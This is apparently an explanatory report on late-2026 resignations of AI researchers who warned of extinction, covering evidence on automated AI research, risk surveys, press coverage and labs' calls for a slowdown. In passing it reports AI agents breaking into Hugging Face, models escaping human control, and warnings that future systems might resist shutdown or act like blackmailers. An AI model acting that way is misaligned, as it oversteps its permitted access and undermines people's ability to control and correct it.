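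The ceiling in Amdahl's law depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If AI cut their share from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 50 times. Lambert thinks researchers' most valuable skills are intuition and the ability to manage complexity, so the ceiling depends on whether AI is acquiring those skills.

### AI that chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured one part of this skill by testing 20 AI models on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code in every attempt. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

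Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the computing time the models needed with that of the best human attempt at each task. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a given score and the model took 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks and results varied greatly between them. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

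These results are awkward for Lambert, because designing experiments is the kind of work he expected to hold AI back. But while the models were getting much faster at reaching an expert's result, the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, had doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. That looks closer to what Lambert described than to a runaway loop, although steady doubling is still faster than the linear progress he predicted.

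Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by using an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None had a component that was missing from the existing literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. This fits Lambert's doubt that AI will find the next big approach by itself. However, the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72 per cent combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned an existing recipe and 8 per cent modified one. The tasks may have left little room for invention.

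TasteVal does not test the choice of which problems are worth solving. Its tasks also run on one chip and are easy to score, while frontier research uses far more chips and rarely has a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. Models were also worse than the best humans at recognising when an improvement was due to chance. However, a lab could spend much more on each run than Jaffe and Sherburn did, and may not yet have trained its models specifically for this skill.

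When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better research judgement alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that frontier research behaves like their eight tasks.

There is less evidence on how well AI models choose research problems. Anthropic built a test called *TASTE* from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that human researchers agree with its preferred answers 77 per cent of the time. Its model Claude Fable 5 scored 60 per cent at its highest reasoning effort, compared with 50 for guessing. In a discussion of the test, a reader objected that the human judges, unlike the models, had discussed and revised their scores. The judges' initial agreement was close to chance, so even experts may find it hard to define good judgement about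 research.

Progress may therefore be uneven. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of the research, found that models can train themselves well when their answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, but do worse in other areas. Whether a model's aims are sound is among the hardest things to check, so friction could slow alignment research more than capabilities research. That would support Bilal Chughtai's argument that capabilities are outrunning safety.

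Lambert also argues against a common view among researchers. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, reports that 20 of 25 people interviewed for a study ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that there is no clear framework for thinking about how self-improvement would turn out, which would mean that neither side should be very confident.

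Even if Lambert is right about the pace, his conclusion about extinction does not follow from that alone. He expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. Slower progress would give people more time to find and fix dangerous faults, but they would still have to fix them.

### Judgement inside the labs

Lambert wrote that many employees of frontier labs, especially at Anthropic, are "out of touch" and work with "a religious energy". He mostly blames the setting and says his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly agree. He offers no measurements to support this impression. He may also have an interest of his own, since strict limits on frontier AI could restrict the open research his non-profit promotes.

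He makes a better argument about track records. Many lab researchers bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right about its progress, which may make them too sure of what comes next. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives some support for distinguishing forecasts of AI's progress from forecasts of its consequences. Three-quarters of its forecasters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The group's median forecasts on tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate. That accuracy is a reason to listen to them about capabilities, but it is weak evidence about whether capable AI would kill everyone.

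Self-selection could produce high estimates even if the labs distort nobody's judgement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event at Harvard about the danger, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50 per cent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, though the wording and dates of the questions also differed.

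Anthropic probably attracts worried people similarly. But selection can also work the other way, because people who find the risk intolerable may refuse to join or leave, as Coxon did. A lab could separate selection from the effect of working there by asking recruits for their estimate of the risk on their first day and again a year later.

### Share sales and the marketing suspicion

Other critics suspect that talk of extinction helps to sell AI. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public within the same fortnight in June. By September, OpenAI was reportedly aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion, although Nolan reported that its sale had slipped towards 2027.

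Editors at the technology site TechCrunch debated the suspicion after Coxon resigned, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 summarised their arguments. Kirsten Korosec said that warnings can work as a boast, because nobody would worry about losing control of a weak model. Investors might pay more for a company whose technology seems dangerous. Korosec did not think the warnings were necessarily planned as marketing, and accepted that many of the people giving them were probably worried. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents did not look like polished publicity, and made it seem that companies had not fully mastered their own models.

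The suspicion about motives does not fit Coxon or Hubinger well. Coxon denied it and gave up Anthropic equity to leave, and Hubinger had voiced the same fears inside the company in 2025. Korosec's version is harder to refute because a sincere warning can still make a product look powerful.

The warnings also had a commercial cost. On 10 September, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* (Koopman, 2026) described Anthropic defending its safety record while it was courting investors. In November, before its shares began trading, Nobel and Turing prize winners signed a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026).

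Anthropic repeated the warning in its prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company's statement that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Reportedly Warns Models Might Exhibit Behaviours Resembling Blackmail* (IBTimes UK, 2026) adds that the company warned of future systems that might resist shutdown. These warnings are weak evidence about motive, because American law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and investors can sue if they don't.

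Anthropic's share sale did not settle whether warnings of doom attract or repel investors. The company priced its shares at $83, above the expected range, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, which could support the view that the warnings attract investors. But in September people had talked of a value close to $2 trillion, and the shortfall could support the opposite view. Tangermann also describes worries about data-centre debt and a scandal at Nvidia, so nobody can isolate the effect of the warnings.

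### What a 10 per cent chance means

Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is a *subjective probability*, a measure of how strongly someone believes something will happen. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count.

Subjective probabilities can still be good or bad. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10 per cent chance of rain. Nobody can check an extinction forecast this way, because extinction is a single event and nobody would survive to record it. Critics can only test whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent with one another, examine the reasons for them, and look at the forecaster's record on related questions.

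The estimates vary widely, which suggests that the evidence does not constrain them much. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists figures from several prominent people for "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99 per cent and Elon Musk about 20 per cent. Yann LeCun gives no figure but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton says 10 to 20 per cent, while admitting that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Some of these estimates cover only extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

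Lambert's judgement that extinction is too unlikely to discuss is also a subjective probability, and he gives no figure for it. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year, which governments would normally consider enough to discuss. To justify ignoring the risk, he would need a much smaller number, or an argument that discussing it does more harm than good.

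### What surveys have found

Surveys make the estimates less dependent on a few famous people. The best-known surveys come from the research group AI Impacts. Nolan reports that the typical respondent to its 2022 survey gave a 5 per cent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10 per cent when the question was about humans being unable to control advanced AI.

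That difference is odd, because extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but describing a specific route to extinction seems to have made it more believable. The samples were also small. AI Impacts received responses from 738 researchers, about 17 per cent of those it contacted, and fewer than 200 answered each of these questions.

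Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 15 per cent of those they contacted responded. The median answer to the general question was again 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. A newspaper can therefore truthfully report the "average" estimate as 5 per cent or 16 per cent, depending on whether it uses the median or the mean.

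Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported concerns that the survey was biased towards alarm. The response rate was 15 per cent, and people already interested in the danger may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in July 2025, when Katja Grace told AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that they would be out soon.

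Other large surveys asked about attitudes. A University College London team surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and found them divided about AI's effects on society, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could favour that policy while thinking the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, or while worrying mainly about jobs.

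The most useful recent figures come from a panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute questioned between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median estimates for an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of people die within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
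| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Almost any extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so the panel's figures for extinction should be even lower. But a permanent loss of control that everyone survived would not count in the survey. The experts answered before the Hugging Face break-in, and some may have raised their estimates since.

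The panel supports Lambert's distinction between extinction and smaller disasters. Its median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. But these experts do not think people can ignore a 10 per cent chance of losing a tenth of humanity this century, even if that chance applies only under rapid progress.

Much of the difference between surveys comes from how they define the harm. Scribner reproduces a study by MIT and the University of Queensland in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 per cent. MIT Sloan says the researchers questioned the experts anonymously over three rounds in late 2025. The experts' figure is more than 20 times the Forecasting Research Institute's 1 per cent for 2030, but the institute's figure is for the deaths of 800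 million people, and "catastrophic harm" can fall far short of that.

### A decade and the end of the decade

Nolan described the 10 per cent answer from 2022 as close to Hubinger's figure. But the 2022 question had no deadline and included outcomes other than extinction, whereas Hubinger put the chance of all humans dying within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

Hubinger's "within a decade" and Coxon's "by the end of the decade" also cover different periods, so the same total risk implies a different yearly risk for each. If the yearly risk *r* is constant, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − *r*)^10. A 10 per cent risk over ten years makes this 0.9, so *r* is about 1 per cent. Coxon posted about 4.3 years before the end of 2030, so a 10 per cent risk by then means about 2.4 per cent a year.

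| Claim | Risk by the end of 2030 | Risk over ten years | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent within a decade | 4.4% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 per cent by the end of 2030 | 10% | 22% | 2.4% |
| "Could kill us all" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

By the same method, the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for rapid progress come to about 0.2 per cent a year up to 2050. Hubinger's minimum is about five times as high, even though it is for a much worse outcome and does not assume rapid progress.

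Assuming a constant risk is only a convenient way to compare these claims. Hubinger thinks the danger from current models is low, so he presumably expects most of the risk to come later in the decade, when AI may be much more capable. If there were no risk in the first five years, the risk in each of the last five would have to be about 2.1 per cent to reach his minimum.

Coxon's claim cannot be used in such a calculation, because "could" gives no probability. Scribner applied Hubinger's timeframe to the whole group when he wrote that "AI researchers" had acknowledged a non-zero chance of extinction in the next decade. A reader who combined that summary with Hubinger's 10 per cent and Coxon's deadline would get a forecast that neither man had made.

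## How the resignations shaped the news

Within about five hours of Jacob Coxon's first post, reporters put his deadline and Evan Hubinger's endorsement in the same headline. A week later, AFP could mention the resignations in one sentence of its interview with Yoshua Bengio, without names, and expect readers to understand.

### From the first post to the Bengio interview

The Wall Street Journal published the story first. Lambert writes that Coxon arranged the exclusive before he posted. Coxon's thread went up at 00.04 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 9 September. According to the blogger paddo, sceptics found that the newspaper's article went online 18 minutes earlier, which would be about 23.46 on 8 September. The 18 minutes is less certain than the time of Coxon's post because paddo is passing on other people's findings.

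Hubinger replied at 01.27 UTC. The New Indian Express had AFP's report online by 05.03, assuming its timestamp is in Indian time. Stanciuc's article for The Next Web appeared at 07.33, and Semafor published Chivers's article, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), at 10.33. Nolan's Fortune article followed at 14.35. ABC7, a Los Angeles television station, posted the Associated Press (AP) report, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), at 20.03, and The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, posted Bloomberg's at 04.29 on 10 September. The three agencies probably released their reports earlier, because they send stories to subscribers first.

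Garfinkle's *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (2026) quotes a Fortune colleague as saying that Coxon began giving interviews the day he posted his thread. By 10 September he had talked to Anderson Cooper on CNN. That same day, Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026) ran as a separate story based on his Axios interview, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts. Profiles followed, including Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) on 17 September, which reports that he posted the thread from a park bench in San Francisco.

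Bilal Chughtai posted at 20.13 UTC on Monday 14 September, judging by the post's ID number. About nine hours later, an Indian newspaper published Kanchwala's report on him and Josh Engels. Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post* (2026) followed within 20 minutes. Reuters and Bloomberg covered Chughtai, and newspapers in Pakistan and South Africa ran the Reuters story on 15 September. The Korea Times posted AFP's interview with Bengio at 17.56 on 16 September, just under eight days after Coxon's first post.

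### How many people saw the posts

The AP reported that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives a similar figure for views rather than people, which is safer because one person can view a post several times. By 13 September, the first post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, according to paddo.

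| Post | Views | When counted |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's first post | 169 million | 13 September 2026 |
| Hubinger's reply | 37.2 million | About 10 September 2026 |
| Coxon's third post, with "could kill us all" | 24.1 million | About 10 September 2026 |
| Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | By September 2026 |
| Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million | First 48 hours |

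Coxon's first post had nearly 28 times as many views as Leike's. His third post, which contained his best-known sentence, had less than a quarter of the first post's views in the early days, and Hubinger's reply had more views than the post itself. Many people who know the words "kill us all" probably read them in a headline or heard them on television.

These figures cover only X, and neither Lichtenberg nor paddo gives a count of articles or searches. It is therefore harder to say how much more press coverage Coxon received than the people who resigned before him.

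### Eight headlines

| Date | Published by | Headline | Opening or summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | AFP, in The New Indian Express | "'AI could kill us by decade-end': Anthropic researcher quits; safety executive backs claim" | A researcher is leaving the industry and accuses both companies of "playing with our lives" |
| 9 September | Chivers, for Semafor | "AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'" | One Anthropic researcher has quit |
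| 9 September | Nolan, for Fortune | "Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'" | An Anthropic engineer has publicly resigned |
| 9 September | AP, on ABC7 | "'Gambling with our lives': Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about AI development dangers" | A researcher is resigning, "echoing concerns" inside and outside the industry |
| 10 September | Bloomberg, in The National | "'AI could kill us all': Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits ..." | Coxon urges workers not to "underestimate" self-improving superintelligence |
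| 15 September | Hindustan Times | "Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post ..." | A DeepMind safety researcher "has resigned from his position" |
| 15 September | Reuters, in Daily Maverick | "Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'" | A former employee "became the latest AI researcher to warn" |
| 16 September | AFP, in The Korea Times | "'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio" | Bengio says humanity is losing control of AI |

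Three of the five headlines about Coxon quote "gambling with our lives". AFP's report opens with "playing with our lives" in quotation marks but quotes his actual words further down. The French verb *jouer* means both "to play" and "to gamble", so the phrase may have been translated into French and back.

Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Bloomberg's headline omitted whose belief this was and presented it as an unqualified prediction. The AP toned the claim down, writing that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life".

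Reuters put "kill all humans" in quotation marks in its headline about Chughtai, but the phrase was Hubinger's. In the passage Reuters quotes, Chughtai wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all". The meaning is the same, but a reader would assume the words in the headline were Chughtai's.

Critics also helped to spread the phrase "kill us all". It appears in the titles of Tenbarge (2026), *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, and Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. Forlini complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about the threat. The title of Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also includes "by 2030", combining Hubinger's words with Coxon's deadline.

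### How separate cases became a series

The National captioned a picture of Coxon's post "the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings". Chughtai's warning followed five days later, and news reports linked it to the earlier ones. Reuters wrote that he "adds to warnings", and a Pakistani newspaper that carried Reuters' story wrote that he "joins Anthropic researchers". The News International's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns autonomous AI could wipe out humanity* (2026) placed him in "a growing chorus of whistleblowers". Kanchwala began with the words "Just days after", referring to Coxon's warning.

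This was a fair description of the warnings. Chughtai echoed Coxon's wording and spoke while the world was paying attention. But he had left Google DeepMind in July, and readers could easily conclude that he quit after Coxon, or even because of him. The Hindustan Times phrase "exit post" encourages that mistake. Reuters gave the July date, but several paragraphs down.

Chughtai also thought a safe outcome was still possible, but none of these headlines about him mentions that. Kanchwala's summary of his post covers his fears, proposals and next job but omits this view. The headlines also left out Coxon's optimism about agreements between American labs. These omissions make both men sound more pessimistic than they were.

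Few reports mentioned that Coxon had changed jobs inside Anthropic. According to Free Press Journal's profile, he arranged a move from training models to researching their safety a week before he resigned, but it did not relieve his "feeling of impending doom". The move complicates the usual picture of a capabilities researcher who suddenly quit. He had apparently tried what safety researchers who stay recommend, though a week was hardly long enough to test it.

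"Whistleblower" is also a doubtful label for Coxon. Kanchwala used it, and so did Ma (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*. The word usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing, but Coxon released no documents and accused Anthropic of no specific misconduct. Much of what he described was an opinion that his colleagues then repeated under their own names.

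### "Workers from major companies"

AFP's report of 9 September gave Coxon's name, age, job and two employers. Its Bengio interview a week later described him and the others as "workers from major companies". Semafor's headline on the first morning had already attributed Coxon's phrase to "AI researchers", although it came from one person. AFP had better grounds for using the plural, since Joe Benton, Engels and Chughtai had all spoken publicly by the time of the interview.

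AFP's sentence is accurate, but readers cannot tell how many people it refers to. "Workers" also suggests a broad range of employees, perhaps even a labour dispute, when all four were technical researchers. Without making the sentence longer, AFP could have written that four researchers who recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind had warned of existential danger.

AFP wrote that fears had intensified "as" the workers resigned, which could mean that the resignations caused the fear, resulted from it or merely happened at the same time. All three are partly true. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed the public before Coxon resigned and helped prompt him to speak, and his posts then alarmed many more people.

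More than 1,300 employees signed the July letter asking the US government to help the labs pace AI, so it was better evidence than the resignations of how common the fear was among staff. But by mid-September the letter was seven weeks old and hardly news, and a resignation makes a simpler story than a request for policy tools.

### Why this resignation spread

Nolan's explanation on the first day was that people still working at Anthropic had publicly agreed with Coxon. Paddo argues that people inside the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations, and borrows the term "preference cascade" from Zvi Mowshowitz. In such a cascade, people who privately hold an opinion see someone else state it and conclude that they can safely do the same. Each person who speaks up makes it safer for the next.

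The number of views of Hubinger's reply supports this. But the reaction was far smaller in July, when many more employees showed their agreement by signing the letter, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Hubinger's bluntness may have mattered more than his agreement, since he wrote that AI could kill all humans, while the signatories had asked for tools to pace its development.

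The AP's report appeared more than 18 hours after Hubinger replied and does not mention him, so the story could evidently spread without him. X could show how much Hubinger added by releasing hourly views of Coxon's first post. A sharp rise after 01.27 UTC would support Nolan's explanation. Lichtenberg also slightly overstates the support from inside Anthropic by counting Benton as a researcher there, when Benton had left about 11 days before Coxon posted.

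Lambert instead says that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and recent scientific breakthroughs by AI had made the audience more receptive than it was to earlier warnings. He also thinks that fear is the simplest story and the hardest to ignore. Forlini, whom Garfinkle quotes, says the break-in gave people a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Lichtenberg also points to the backlash against data centres. Three polling and tracking organisations found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, when Sharma's resignation drew little notice. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter. By September, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity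 rates.

But people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without fearing extinction. The polls show that more people were ready to distrust AI companies, while the break-in is more direct evidence about whether companies can control their models. Sharma's letter attracted less attention than Coxon's post, but this is also weak evidence about timing because the letter was vaguer. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but Leike had complained that safety was losing out to products, whereas Coxon gave a time by which everyone would be dead.

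Lichtenberg offers a less flattering explanation, applying Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an *availability cascade* to Coxon. People judge a danger partly by how easily it comes to mind. When they hear about it often, it seems more likely, so they talk about it more and others hear about it too. This can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one, so 169 million views are no evidence for or against Hubinger's 10 per cent.

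Public unease seems the best explanation for why people were receptive in September 2026, and plain wording for why Coxon's post in particular spread. His colleagues' agreement then made the story hard to dismiss as one man's panic. Some help with publicity at the start is still possible.

### Was there a coordinated campaign?

Lambert accepts that Coxon planned his announcement, but calls it opportunistic media coordination rather than "a mass political campaign". He points out that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day, which made events look more organised than they may have been.

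On 24 September, the news outlet Pirate Wires alleged more specifically that DEY., a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organisation. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, copied the outlet's summary to an internet forum.

| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence |
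|---|---|---|
| Coxon arranged the Wall Street Journal story before posting | Lambert | Lambert states it as fact, and the newspaper ran the exclusive |
| Three AI policy accounts quoted his posts within 15 minutes | Sceptics, according to paddo | Anyone can check the posts' times |
| He told AI safety groups in private chats and asked them to spread his posts | Lambert | Suspicion only |
| Prominent politicians may have known beforehand | Lambert | Suspicion only |
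| DEY. was booking his interviews | Pirate Wires, in SmokingJoe's copy | Anonymous sources |
| DEY. had already booked the AI safety advocate Nate Soares for interviews overlapping with Coxon's announcement | Pirate Wires, in SmokingJoe's copy | One anonymous source |

If DEY. booked the interviews, Coxon's denial was wrong, or at least incomplete. But the firm could have started booking them after the post went viral. Only the claim about Soares would show that DEY. knew of the announcement in advance, and that claim comes from one person. Dated emails or a contract could settle whether it did.

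An exclusive is also an ordinary way to announce something. Paddo notes that Dario Amodei's essay on pacing had a coordinated launch of its own, with four chief executives in one news cycle. Planning can explain why Coxon's posts spread quickly at first, but many organisations plan publicity and very few reach 100 million views. Lambert thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how widely the posts would spread.

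### The attacks on Coxon

Critics first questioned Coxon's experience. Tenbarge repeated a report that he had spent about six weeks at Anthropic, "or at most a few months". Paddo cited the Daily Caller as saying that Coxon started in July, which would mean he stayed about two months, but also wrote that he was there for four. Four months matches the May start date given in the retelling of his New York magazine interview, the account closest to Coxon himself. His own post was ambiguous, because "three years doing pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic" can be read as three years at each company.

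Even by the shortest of these figures, he spent more than two years at OpenAI. A brief stay at Anthropic limits what he could have learned about the company, but Hubinger confirmed the most important part.

Others attacked Coxon's motives. In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall that the story had become "a lot more complicated", and the site tagged the article "AI fearmongering" and "Bernie Sanders". Marcus describes a thread that portrayed Coxon as a Democratic operative "without real evidence". He suspects that the false claims about Coxon's time at Anthropic came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile, and he considers it absurd to suggest that Coxon was an entry-level employee.

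Marcus's defence is more credible because he thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction. He accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the labs believe, but not as an expert on how a war between humans and machines would go, and complains that the media "too rarely distinguishes" between the two. Lambert, who also rejects the forecast, cites the established AI researchers who knew Coxon and vouched for his intentions. Paddo found the evidence for Coxon's links to safety-advocacy fellowships weaker than the evidence about the exclusive, but noted that nobody had answered the claims about those links.

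### What prompted AFP to interview Bengio

AFP interviewed Bengio on 15 September, the day before Canada and Germany announced their funding for LawZero. The funding was an obvious reason to talk to him then, even if Coxon had never resigned. Without it, it is much less clear why AFP would have interviewed him that day.

The resignations nevertheless shaped how AFP presented the interview. AFP mentions them in the second paragraph, before Bengio's Turing Award, and the funding only in the ninth. The funding was probably the occasion for the interview, and the resignations helped turn it from a story about a research grant into one about public fear. AFP did not need the resignations for its headline, since it had used "loss of control" in a headline about Bengio's report in February 2025, long before any of the four resigned.

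### October and November

News reporters continued to present the resignations as a series. When David Robinson left OpenAI in October, Bloomberg described him as joining "a growing chorus" of employees, nearly the same words The News International had used for Chughtai.

Commentators began to ask who profits from the fear. Serazio argued on 9 October that extinction warnings can advertise how powerful the technology is (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). A week later, Messer wrote in Fortune that everyone selling the extinction story "is selling you something" (*The death of humanity*, 2026). In the British magazine Prospect, Ball called extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself" (*We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, 2026). Tenbarge had made a similar accusation in the first week, describing a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic".

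Coxon had accused the companies of recklessly risking extinction, and these writers treated the warning about extinction as the companies' own message. They had some reason to, since Amodei had publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said.

By late November, a journalist could introduce Bengio without mentioning the resignations. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) opens by introducing him as the world's most cited living scientist and a "godfather" of AI.

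## What companies and governments did next

Jacob Coxon's posts changed the public discussion within a day, but their effect on what anyone did is harder to show. The frontier labs had been discussing a slowdown for three months by then, and much of what they promised in September extended efforts they had already begun.

### Before 8 September

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by competing, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone held back than if everyone competed.

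On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, lab employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported on it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and by 2 August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Dario Amodei, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to run his own lab.

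The open letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, pointed out that they wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* counted Sam Altman among the AI leaders who supported pacing, so he held this position six weeks before Coxon resigned.

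The companies slowed down a little in August, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused training. Nolan reports that they did so partly because of the staff concern that had produced the letter. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks.

On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough and told them about the stronger model it had begun training on 28 August. A company can pause to repair its security and then train a stronger model without contradicting itself, but such a pause gives alignment researchers little time to catch up.

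### The executives call for a slower pace

In the week Coxon resigned, Altman told a companywide meeting that OpenAI might slow its development, possibly together with other labs, though some might refuse. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*, relaying a Bloomberg report, mentions Coxon as background but does not say that Altman referred to him. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) instead links his remarks to increasingly capable systems and the recent incidents in which models escaped human control.

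OpenAI also asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies can use them to keep prices high or avoid improving their products. A court could see an agreement to delay better AI models this way, even if the companies' motive was safety.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, and that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so the labs could coordinate. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

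*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Gibson and Murphy, 2026) notes that Amodei's essay appeared days after Coxon resigned. But Amodei attributes his change of mind to recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in, and says he became convinced "over the last few months". He had also signed the July letter. Four days is enough time to write 3,800 words, but it is short for arranging a new company commitment as well. He may have had a draft ready and published it sooner because of Coxon's resignation. A draft dated August would show that he did not write the essay in response to the resignation, though it would not explain why he published it that Saturday.

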